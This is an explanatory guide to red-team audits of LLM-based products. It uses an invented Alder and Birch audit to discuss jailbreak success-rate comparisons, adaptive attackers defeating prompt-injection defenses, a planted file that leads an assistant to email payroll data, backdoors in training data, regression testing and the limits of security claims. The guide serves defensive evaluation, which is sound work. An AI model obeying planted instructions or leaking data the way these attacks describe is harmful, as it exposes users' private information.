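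A judge's error rates may differ from one product to another. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give an example with two systems that both have a true success rate of 50%. The judge is right about 80% of the answers from each, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on them, so the reported rates are 46% and 60%. They also cite cases in which judges mistook one model's distinctive safe answers for harmful ones, or counted invented nonsense as a success. A company that changes its model should therefore check its judge again.

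For permission flaws, ordinary code can do much of the judging by searching for canary numbers and checking the test mailbox. A person should read all the remaining flagged attempts and a random sample of the unflagged ones. In the example above, the judge leaves 933 attempts unflagged. If a person reads 100 of them and finds no missed successes, the rest could still contain as many as 27, more than the 18 that the judge found.

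The order in which graders read the material also affects their ratings. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) have graders rate a request before they see the model's answer, because a harmless answer makes the request look innocent and a dangerous one makes it look malicious. The graders also rate the whole conversation, since three partial answers can add up to a working tool. In an audit from ordinary accounts, the judge can check whether the account was allowed to make the request, and only then open the reply. The judge can then read the whole conversation for a secret revealed one digit at a time.

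### Why two success rates may not be comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues say that success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and the tests measure those quantities accurately. Failing the first condition, they say, is like a medical trial that compares two-year survival with a new drug to three-year survival with an old one.

A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model comply with a request it should refuse. One study reported that its new jailbreak method succeeded 89% of the time and an older method 31%. But the study gave the new method 392 attempts per request and counted the best answer, while it gave the older method only one attempt. An attack with a 1% chance of success would work at least once in 392 independent attempts about 98% of the time. The comparison therefore didn't show that the new method was better.

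Chouldechova and colleagues sent unmodified harmful requests to an older Meta model 50 times each, with the randomness setting turned up. They succeeded at least once with 83% of the requests. In another study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on that model, and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the apparent power of the elaborate methods may have come from repetition.

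In another of their experiments, raising the randomness setting increased the chance of at least one success in 49 answers, while the success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% at all but the highest settings. More randomness made some successful requests less reliable, but it gave a small chance of success to others that had almost never worked. A developer who checked only the single-attempt rate would have missed this increase.

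Some tests count harmless responses as successful attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that a study had used to test for forbidden political activity, and judged that only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model complied. Similarly, one audit may count any disclosure of the system prompt as a success, while another counts only disclosures of forbidden customer data.

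Results can change even when the model and the benchmark keep the same names. In Gray Swan's results for Opus 5 at its release, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0%, while Anthropic's later report gives 4.8%. The later test had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and it let filters pass some requests to older models, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that the model got worse.

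A company can avoid most of these problems when it compares its own product before and after a fix. It should change only the fix and keep the attacks, number of attempts, settings and judge the same. It also needs enough attempts. If an attack succeeds 12 times in 60 before a new filter and 5 times in 60 afterward, the Wilson intervals are about 12% to 32% and 4% to 18%. These ranges overlap, so the filter may have helped much less than the drop from 12 to 5 would indicate.

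### Which findings to fix first

Managers can rank findings by the harm they could cause, the access an attacker needs and how reliably the attack works. The table uses invented results from the Alder and Birch audit.

| Finding | Harm | Access needed | Reliability | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch can fetch Alder's reports through the assistant | One customer reads another's files | Any customer account | 20 of 20 | Switch off the tool today |
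| The contractor can read the forgotten salary sheet | Colleagues' salaries leak | Any Alder account | 10 of 10 | Close the sharing link today |
| A planted file makes the manager's assistant email payroll data | Salaries leave the company | An Alder account, and the manager must ask for a summary | 6 of 60 | Require confirmation before email this week |
| The assistant reveals its system prompt, which contains no secrets | Helps with other attacks | Any account | 30 of 50 | Review it in the next release |

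Low reliability shouldn't lower a finding's rank much if the attacker can easily try again. An attack that works 10% of the time has an 88% chance of working at least once in 20 independent attempts. The planted-file attack is harder to repeat because each attempt needs the manager to request another summary, and an odd email might make her suspicious.

Average success rates don't help rank attacks. CAISI found that running a malicious script succeeded often and could lead to many further attacks, while stealing a large amount of data succeeded less often but would do serious harm. The 57% average, which also included the harmless email, doesn't show either finding. Multiplying a harm score by a success rate can hide the same distinction, because a rare leak of every customer's records could get the same score as a frequent nuisance.

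The Japan AI Safety Institute advises planning repairs in stages, with emergency, provisional and fundamental measures. For the report tool, the emergency measure is to switch it off. If customers can't do without it, a provisional version might offer only reports that an employee has approved. The fundamental repair is an authorization check on every call.

### Code, filters and prompts

The best fix for a permission flaw is usually an authorization check in ordinary code, which engineers can test with every role and every tool. The check may have bugs or enforce the wrong permissions, but engineers know how to find those errors.

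Filters and changes to the system prompt are useful when the harm depends on meaning, such as when a planted instruction makes a summary misleading. They are quick to add and can catch wording nobody has seen before. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends them partly because they tolerate some variation in what users type and what the model answers, but it warns that they can't reliably prevent attacks. Chen and colleagues found that defenses in the prompt lowered success rates in agents such as Claude Code, but attacks still succeeded more than a quarter of the time against the most robust agent they tested. They also recommend controls outside the model.

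A new filter can also create a weakness. Anthropic's filter sent suspicious coding requests to Opus 4.8, a model that the attacks could beat. On Gray Swan's broader benchmark, though, switching models made almost no difference to the attacks' success rate. The only way to learn whether a filter weakens a particular product is to test the whole product again with the filter on.

### Retesting against an attacker who adapts

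To check a fix, testers first repeat the original attack word for word from the same account. If it still works, the fix has failed. If it doesn't, the developers may only have blocked that wording, so testers also need to try other ways to reach the same goal. For a code fix, they should try the other tools that could return the same data. For a filter, they might change the language, file type or conversation length.

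Someone other than the repair's author should write the variants, and the author shouldn't see all of them beforehand. CAISI similarly developed attacks on one random set of tasks and measured them on another. The strongest known attack had succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 11% of the time. New attacks, written for that model with the UK AI Security Institute, raised the rate to 81%. They also worked in three simulated settings that the attackers hadn't used to develop them.

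The testers should know how the repair works, because a patient attacker could learn much of it by experimenting. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues that Anthropic cites, reports that stronger attacks adapted to their targets bypass defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Anthropic's coding tests show how misleading results from an older attacker can be. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker, then built a stronger version with longer training and more varied attacks. Each version made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned before answering, with and without a filter that looks for injected instructions in tool results.

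| Model | Original attacker, no filter | Original attacker, filter | Stronger attacker, no filter | Stronger attacker, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the original attacker but much worse against the stronger one. The filter cut the stronger attacker's success rate by about four-fifths for Opus 5 but only about a fifth for Sonnet 5. Even with the filter on, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios against Opus 5.

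Anthropic points out that this attacker had advantages a real one would usually lack. Gray Swan trained it on the same 40 scenarios it later attacked, whereas outsiders rarely know their target so well, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. The success rates therefore come from a stress test and don't predict how often real attacks would succeed. But an account holder is better placed than most outsiders because they can practice on the real product with their own files. A malicious employee could perfect a planted document in private and upload it to a shared folder only once. Alerts triggered by repeated attempts against a victim would miss the practice.

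People are also still good at finding new attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against every model, although some models were much more resistant than others.

The retest must also include normal work. A filter that blocks every request for a summary would stop the attack in the planted file, but it would also ruin the product. Chen and colleagues' benchmark has 2,806 harmless tasks alongside its 3,876 attacks, so that developers can see how much a defense interferes with normal use. Oathout and colleagues count the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure, and they write each topic in four versions to check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. For Alder,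 the four versions could range from the personnel manager asking about her department's pay to the contractor asking for the same file. Small error rates matter, because a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests would interrupt 1,000 a day on a product that handles 100,000.

This work needs people after the audit officially ends. In the Japanese guide, the red team disbands once management approves the repair plan, although it also suggests further red teaming, if necessary, to confirm the repairs. Before the team disbands, the company should reserve a few days of at least one tester's time for this work.

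### The regression suite

A regression suite is a set of tests that run after every change to check whether an old flaw has returned. For an LLM feature, it should contain every attack that worked, with its full conversation and planted files, and several variants of each. It should also contain direct calls to each tool from each role, searches for canary records by accounts that are not allowed to see them, and ordinary requests that should succeed. Each test should start from a saved copy of the staging environment.

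In tests of ordinary code, any unauthorized result can block the release. Tests that depend on the model need to be repeated and judged against a threshold. If a flaw returns and attacks on it succeed 5% of the time, 20 attempts will miss it 36% of the time. But if the company has accepted a 2% success rate for a minor flaw, 20 attempts will produce at least one success about a third of the time even when nothing has changed. Engineers can use 20 attempts as a first check, then run several hundred more when the result looks worse than before.

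Attacks that beat a resistant model are especially worth keeping. CAISI found in the hijacking contest that these attacks were likely to work on weaker models too, while attacks that beat weak models often failed against stronger ones. A company that keeps them will already have relevant tests if it later switches to a cheaper model. The suite needs its own protection, as the staging copy does.

The team should rerun the full suite when the product switches to a new model, even if that model scores better overall. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the document. But in tests of coding and computer use without the usual extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. Switching models could therefore make a product harder to attack through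 a planted file but easier to misuse through the chat window. The team should also run the suite on a schedule, perhaps once a week, in case a rented model changes without notice.

Stored tests can't cover attack routes that are newer than the tests. Anthropic has found that human researchers consistently outperform automated systems at discovering creative attacks, which is a good reason to bring people back when the product changes in ways the old tests don't cover.

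| Change | Stored tests | Human testing |
|---|---|---|
| New wording in the system prompt | Full run | Only if it changes what the assistant may do |
| New model or model version | Full run with extra attempts | One or two days of open testing |
| New filter | Full run, including ordinary requests | Half a day of trying to get around it |
| New tool, or a tool that can now change data | Full run plus new direct calls | New audit of that tool and its combinations with others |
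| New source of text, such as incoming email | Full run plus new planted files | New audit of indirect injection |
| New roles, sharing rules or service account | Full run with every role | New audit of permissions |
| No major change for a year | Weekly run as usual | New audit with at least one new tester |

The service account in the second-to-last row is easy to miss. An engineer may give it access to one more database to fix an unrelated fault, and the assistant can then read records that none of the stored tests cover.

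## What an audit can and cannot establish

Even after testing and repairs, an audit can't establish whether the product is secure, which is what most readers of the results will want to know. It can support narrower claims, some of them with near certainty.

### Four claims and the evidence for each

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Example from the Alder and Birch audit |
|---|---|---|
| This flaw exists | One success that another person can repeat | Birch's account displayed a canary number from Alder's files |
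| This fix stops this attack | The original attack and new variants, all failing after the repair, while ordinary requests still work | The report tool refuses every request from Birch for an Alder document |
| This route resisted this effort | A full log, a description of the testers and their time, and proof that the attacks reached their target | All 300 of the sales employee's requests for board documents failed |
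| The product is secure | Evidence about every possible attack, which no audit can supply | None |

If Birch's account displays a number that only Alder's files contain, earlier failed attempts don't count against the finding, however many there were. The tester may have made a mistake, or the staging environment may not match the live product, but someone can check both. Even a confirmed finding shows only that a customer could read another's files. To find out whether any customer did, engineers have to search the live product's old logs.

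It is harder to show that a fix works, because attackers can change their methods. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original tests had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defenses, one that marks off the trusted text and one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, had let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks. An automated attacker that kept revising its wording succeeded more than 95% of the time against both, and people in a contest found another 443 successful attacks. The researchers gave their attackers large computing budgets, so these rates don't predict what a typical customer would achieve. They do show that a fix can stop almost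 every attack on a fixed list but very few new attacks adapted to it. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap, with attackers succeeding up to 50% of the time against defenses that had done well on fixed attacks.

Controls in ordinary code can support a stronger claim. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks on nine defensive setups, using an AI attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. That result covers only the secrets in that experiment. Code can easily check for a known password, but it would have more trouble recognizing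 a revenue figure disguised as a meeting date.

Testers can claim that a route resisted an effort only if they describe that effort. Three hundred failed attacks are weak evidence if someone copied the prompts from an old list. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that real attackers may still succeed even if every attack in an exercise fails, because a red team has limited time and resources.

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish three kinds of statement that are easy to confuse. "None of our 300 attempts worked" describes what happened. "Attempts like these rarely work" is an inference about attempts nobody made, and it depends on how the testers chose the 300. "The chat window is safe enough to offer to banks" is an evaluation, which also depends on how much harm the banks would accept.

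Automated testing supports limited estimates of what remains undiscovered. *STADS* (2018) adapts a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't seen. An engineer counts the kinds of behavior that appeared exactly once and divides by the number of attempts. If 2,000 randomly generated requests produced ten such kinds, the chance that the next request will reveal a new kind of behavior is about 0.5%. The figure applies only to requests like those the program generates. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) uses a similar calculation to put an upper limit on the chance that a user will meet an undiscovered defect. In simulated samples of 25, the average estimate was 29.3% and the true figure was 27.7%. But an attacker isn't a random user and will deliberately type things that other customers never would.

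An audit cannot prove that a product is secure, no matter how many results it collects. Herley (2016) explains in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that observation can show that a system is insecure, but never that an arbitrary system is secure. In an IEEE interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness*, he adds that nobody can show that a safeguard is unnecessary either, because an attack it would have stopped could still turn up. If testers recommend five new filters, no later test can prove that any of them is unnecessary. A manager should therefore ask which attack in the log each filter would have stopped.

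Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of computing. Rice's theorem implies that no single procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given nontrivial property, such as never revealing a secret. Spring sees no reason to believe that undiscovered flaws are limited in practice, and recommends repairing flaws quickly and building systems that can withstand a successful attack. *AI Security Is Never Finished*, a post by the security vendor Check Point, describes a related argument by Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt.

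These theorems don't rule out proofs about particular programs. Engineers might prove that every tool call passes through an authorization check, but the proof would not show that the permissions are right. Spring defines a vulnerability as something that allows a violation of the owner's policy, so one can appear without any change to the code, such as when someone puts salary data in a folder open to all staff.

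A company can still make an organized argument for its product by dividing a large claim into small ones. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* describes this approach, in which each claim must be something people can judge true or false, and an argument links it to evidence. The claim "Birch can't read Alder's files" might depend on a filter in the search code, a check in each tool, separate conversation histories and correct permissions. An audit may provide good evidence for three of these and none for the fourth, and the reader can then see which one lacks evidence.

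### What ordinary accounts leave untested

The risk from privileged insiders needs a separate exercise. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* reports that most AI experts fail to consider insider risks. A trusted employee can use an administrator's account in the test copy to try to make the harmful changes that such access allows. The company learns whether a second person had to approve each change and whether it was recorded in a log the administrator couldn't edit.

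A sales employee who looks up three clients a day and copies their records arouses no suspicion, but after six months has almost 400 records. A ten-day audit is too short to observe this, so engineers can generate six months of invented activity, mix in the employee's requests, and run the company's detection rules over the result. Rules that examine one day at a time will probably miss the pattern, but a rule that counts requests over 90 days might catch it.

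Two dishonest colleagues can combine their permissions. One might add a false supplier and the other approve its invoice, each using the assistant for a step they're allowed to take. The sample brief judges each account separately, so it would count neither step as a loss. To cover collusion, a program can list what each pair of roles could see and do together. Twelve roles make 66 pairs, few enough for finance and security staff to mark the dangerous ones. Testers can then try those combinations through the assistant.

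Someone who tampers with training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the model receives a particular trigger. Testers who don't know the trigger may never enter it. The Japan AI Safety Institute considers such tampering very hard to find by red teaming, and recommends checking the data during training and monitoring the live system for triggers and odd behavior. Testers can confirm a specific backdoor or specific poisoned records that investigators already suspect. A company that rents its model can't inspect the original training data, but it can check any documents it uses for fine-tuning.

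An audit also can't find most flaws at the model's supplier, since the sample brief forbids attacks on the supplier's servers. The company can ask the supplier for its own test results and an AI bill of materials, an inventory of the components in an AI system. Engineers can use the inventory to look up known flaws in those components. It doesn't reveal unknown ones, so the contract should require the supplier to report incidents promptly.

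If the company warned its defenders, the audit shows at most that they can recognize an attack they expect. A separate, unannounced exercise tests whether they would notice one during normal work. It can be small, with one tester using two accounts to request a few dozen forbidden reports.

### Estimating what the testers missed

Even within its scope, an audit misses flaws, and the overlap between testers gives a rough idea of how many. Suppose one tester finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 6, or 16. The second tester found 6 of the first tester's 12, which is half. If the second tester also found half of all the flaws in the product, the total is 20, and the pair missed 4. In general,

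estimated total = (first tester's flaws × second tester's flaws) / shared flaws.

Biologists use the Lincoln-Petersen estimator to estimate animal populations. They tag the animals they catch, release them, and later count how many in a second catch have tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains that the two samples must be independent. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), Eick and colleagues brought the method to software by treating the defects each reviewer found as a catch. They applied it to 13 reviews of software requirements and designs, but didn't know the true number of defects, so they couldn't use those reviews to confirm that the estimates were right.

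Because the counts are small, a difference of one shared flaw changes the estimate noticeably. With five shared flaws instead of six, the estimate is 24, and with seven it is about 17. A common adjustment, Chapman's formula, adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the resulting estimate, which gives 19.4 here. It also gives an estimate when the testers share no flaws.

The estimate is usually too low because some flaws are harder to find than others. The first tester's list contains mostly easy flaws, which the second tester is likely to find too, so the second tester seems to have found a larger share of all the flaws than they really did. For example, a product might have 20 easy flaws that each tester has a 50% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones that each has a 5% chance of finding. On average, each tester would find 11 flaws, and about 5 would be on both lists, nearly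 all of them easy. The formula would then give a total of about 24 instead of 40.

Flaws that neither tester could find have no effect on the estimate. If the product also had 15 flaws that appear only in Marathi, two testers who don't speak it would still produce lists of 12 and 10 flaws with 6 in common, and the estimate would still be 20. Time pressure adds to the problem. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reports that some testers with limited time kept returning to one area because harmful answers were easy to produce there.

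Other mistakes push the estimate up. If one tester takes uploads and the other takes tool calls, they will find few of the same flaws, even if together they miss almost none. If testers describe two shared flaws so differently that nobody matches the reports, the overlap falls to 4 and the estimate rises to 30. Ecologists who identify animals by DNA have a similar problem, because a faulty reading creates a "ghost" animal that nobody ever catches again.

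More elaborate models account for differences between flaws and between testers. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) gives an example in which six samples of bug reports contained 12 different bugs, seven of which appeared in only one sample, and the model predicted a total of 24. These models need more than two lists to work well, and they still can't count flaws that nobody on the team could find.

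*Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes another method, in which a company plants known faults and measures how many its testers find. If testers find six of eight planted permission faults and 15 real ones, they have probably found about 75% of the real faults, which suggests a total of 20. The planted faults must be about as hard to find as the real ones, which is difficult to arrange when the real ones may include faults nobody has imagined.

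If, as Spring argues, a product always has more flaws, none of these totals can include them all. It still makes sense to estimate how many flaws these testers could find in this version with this access. The write-up should describe the number that way and say that it is probably too low. The estimate also quickly becomes less useful if developers are rewriting the code.

### Discovery or theater

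Feffer and colleagues made an early and influential case that AI red teaming can become security theater, meaning measures that make people feel safer without doing much to protect them. They examined 104 research papers and six public red-teaming exercises on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Every exercise found problematic behavior, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Companies published specific examples in only half the cases, and often didn't explain their repairs well enough for outsiders to judge them. Feffer and colleagues worry that red teaming could become an "approval-stamping process", in which a company cites the exercise as reassurance without giving details.

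The finding about releases is weaker than it sounds. The researchers searched for published reports, and a company that abandons a model has less reason to publish a report about it. The exercises also took place in 2023 or earlier. In addition, repairing a model before releasing it can be a sensible response. The finding about disclosure is more convincing because it concerns what outsiders could see.

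*Security practices in AI development* (2025) describes how AI companies acknowledge public fears and then point to red teaming as proof that they are already addressing them, which may also influence regulation. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that without a process for ranking, repairing and retesting findings, the work is "merely a performative exercise". It also objects that testers usually start after the product is built, when it is too late to ask whether the task needed AI at all. In *When 'AI red teaming' becomes security theater*, a developer who built and marketed automated red-teaming tools admits that the term "red teaming" gets credibility from cybersecurity, where it means a broad and realistic simulation of an adversary.

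Practitioners reply that the critics are judging red teaming by a standard it isn't meant to meet. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge "a healthy dose of skepticism" about current efforts, but treat red teaming as a way to discover new harms in a whole product. They don't expect any single exercise to certify a product or make it permanently safe. Developers repair what testers find and testers attack again, in a cycle that never ends, and each round should make a successful attack harder.

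The practitioners are right that red teaming can find real problems. Kulkarni's testers found a missing authorization check, and that finding would have been just as valid if the company had ordered the audit only to impress customers. Feffer and colleagues themselves note that, in every case, red teaming revealed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

Critics are right to object when a company answers questions about an audit's limits by saying it was only meant to find problems, then tells customers that red teaming has made the product safe. Vague goals make it easier to claim both, because nobody can say what result would have counted as bad.

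An audit from ordinary accounts can avoid some of that vagueness. Feffer and colleagues distinguish risks that people define differently, such as hateful language, from risks that almost everyone agrees are unacceptable, such as leaks of private data. Of the 104 papers they reviewed, 69 dealt only with disputed risks and 19 only with agreed ones. A contractor reading a colleague's pay review is an agreed harm, and testers can establish whether it happened by planting a canary number in the review. But the audit is still only for show if the company finds the leak and never repairs it.

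### When a company audits itself

A company has good reasons to test itself honestly, since it will bear the consequences of any breach. The UK government's *Vulnerability and penetration testing* notes that internal tests are cheaper than outside ones and that teams can run them more often. But a manager with a release date to meet can influence the result without lying, for example by leaving a weak feature out of scope or rating a serious leak "medium".

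Feffer and colleagues point out that conflicting interests may keep internal teams from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while outside teams may recommend it but often can't enforce it. One remedy is to agree on the conditions for a delay before testing starts, so that nobody has to argue for one in the final week. For example, the heads of security and product could agree in writing that any leak between Alder and Birch will delay the release until testers have confirmed the repair.

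In the Japanese guide, the red team writes a report of its results, which the manager responsible for developing the product uses to write the final report. That manager understands the business and can judge how serious a leak would be, but may also have approved the faulty design. Senior management should receive both reports, with a note listing every finding whose severity changed between them and why.

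Companies can also choose which audits to show. Suppose each audit has a 60% chance of finding a particular serious flaw. If a company runs four independent audits, the chance that at least one misses the flaw is 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%, and the company can show customers only that one. Every auditor could report honestly and customers would still be misled. Customers should ask for a list of all recent audits of the product, including unfinished ones.

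Outside testers reduce these problems but don't remove them, since the company usually pays them and sets the scope. *Vulnerability and penetration testing* advises government teams to use a third party before a service enters public testing or handles real users' data, but warns against relying on third parties alone. *CHECK penetration testing*, the NCSC's description of a UK scheme that sets standards for such tests, compares a penetration test to a doctor's health check. A good result from either is useful but doesn't guarantee that problems won't appear later. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) reports wide support for large-scale testing by third parties and the public, but few attempts to put it into practice.

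### How to read a report

Feffer and colleagues want every red-teaming report to include at least the resources used, the results measured against goals set beforehand, the fixes that followed, and any other evaluations of the same system. They also want companies to name the important risks that testers knew about but did not test. The Japanese guide adds the starting conditions, the routes the testers tried, why they counted an attack as successful, and whether the operators noticed it. Working attack text should stay in a restricted version, since customers can judge most claims without it. Publishing the audit's cost does not help attackers.

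Readers with different responsibilities need different answers.

| Reader | Question | An answer that should prompt more questions |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Did testers in one tenant try to reach another tenant's data through the assistant? | "Our infrastructure passed a penetration test." |
| Customer | Which model, tools and settings did they test, and what has changed since? | "The audit covers our AI." |
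| Customer | What other audits have you had in the past two years? | "This is the relevant one." |
| Manager | Who did the testing, for how long, and what did they know? | "A team of experts tested it thoroughly." |
| Manager | Which findings are still open, and who will repair them by when? | "We have addressed the findings." |
| Manager | What was out of scope, and who will test it? | "Nothing important." |
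| Regulator | What result would have delayed the release? | "We would have considered all the options." |
| Regulator | Who could change a finding before you saw it? | "Management reviewed the report." |
| Regulator | Did the defenders notice the attacks, and had anyone warned them? | "Monitoring was active throughout." |

An audit does not give a regulator a reliable security score. Schneier on Security's *On AI Security* (2026) warns that there is still no "security meter for AI" and recommends managing risk through good assurance processes. A regulator can learn more by checking whether a company retests its repairs and audits each new tool than by comparing the number of flaws two companies found, because the company with more findings may simply have looked harder.

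The following sample uses invented results from the Alder and Birch audit.

> From October 5 to 16, 2026, three testers spent 240 hours attacking version 4.2 of the assistant in a test copy with invented data. They used the four accounts in the brief and confirmed 19 flaws. The most serious let a Birch employee obtain Alder's reports through the assistant in 20 of 20 attempts. Engineers have since added an authorization check to every tool. On November 9, the checks blocked all 60 forbidden calls we made from Birch's account, and permitted requests still worked. We do not know whether any customer used this flaw before the repair, and engineers are searching the live logs. A planted file made the personnel manager's assistant email payroll data in 6 of 60 attempts. The assistant now asks the user to confirm each email. In 60 more attempts it sent nothing without confirmation, but we did not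 test whether a busy manager would confirm without reading. We tried 300 times to obtain board documents from the sales employee's account with one form of request. None of these attempts succeeded, but other forms of request might. In the first two days, two testers working separately found 12 and 10 flaws, with 6 in common. This suggests a total of about 20, which is probably too low because some flaws are harder to find. The operations staff had no warning of the test and did not notice the report requests. We did not test the mobile app, administrators' accounts, misuse over several months, collusion between users, the training data or the model supplier's systems.
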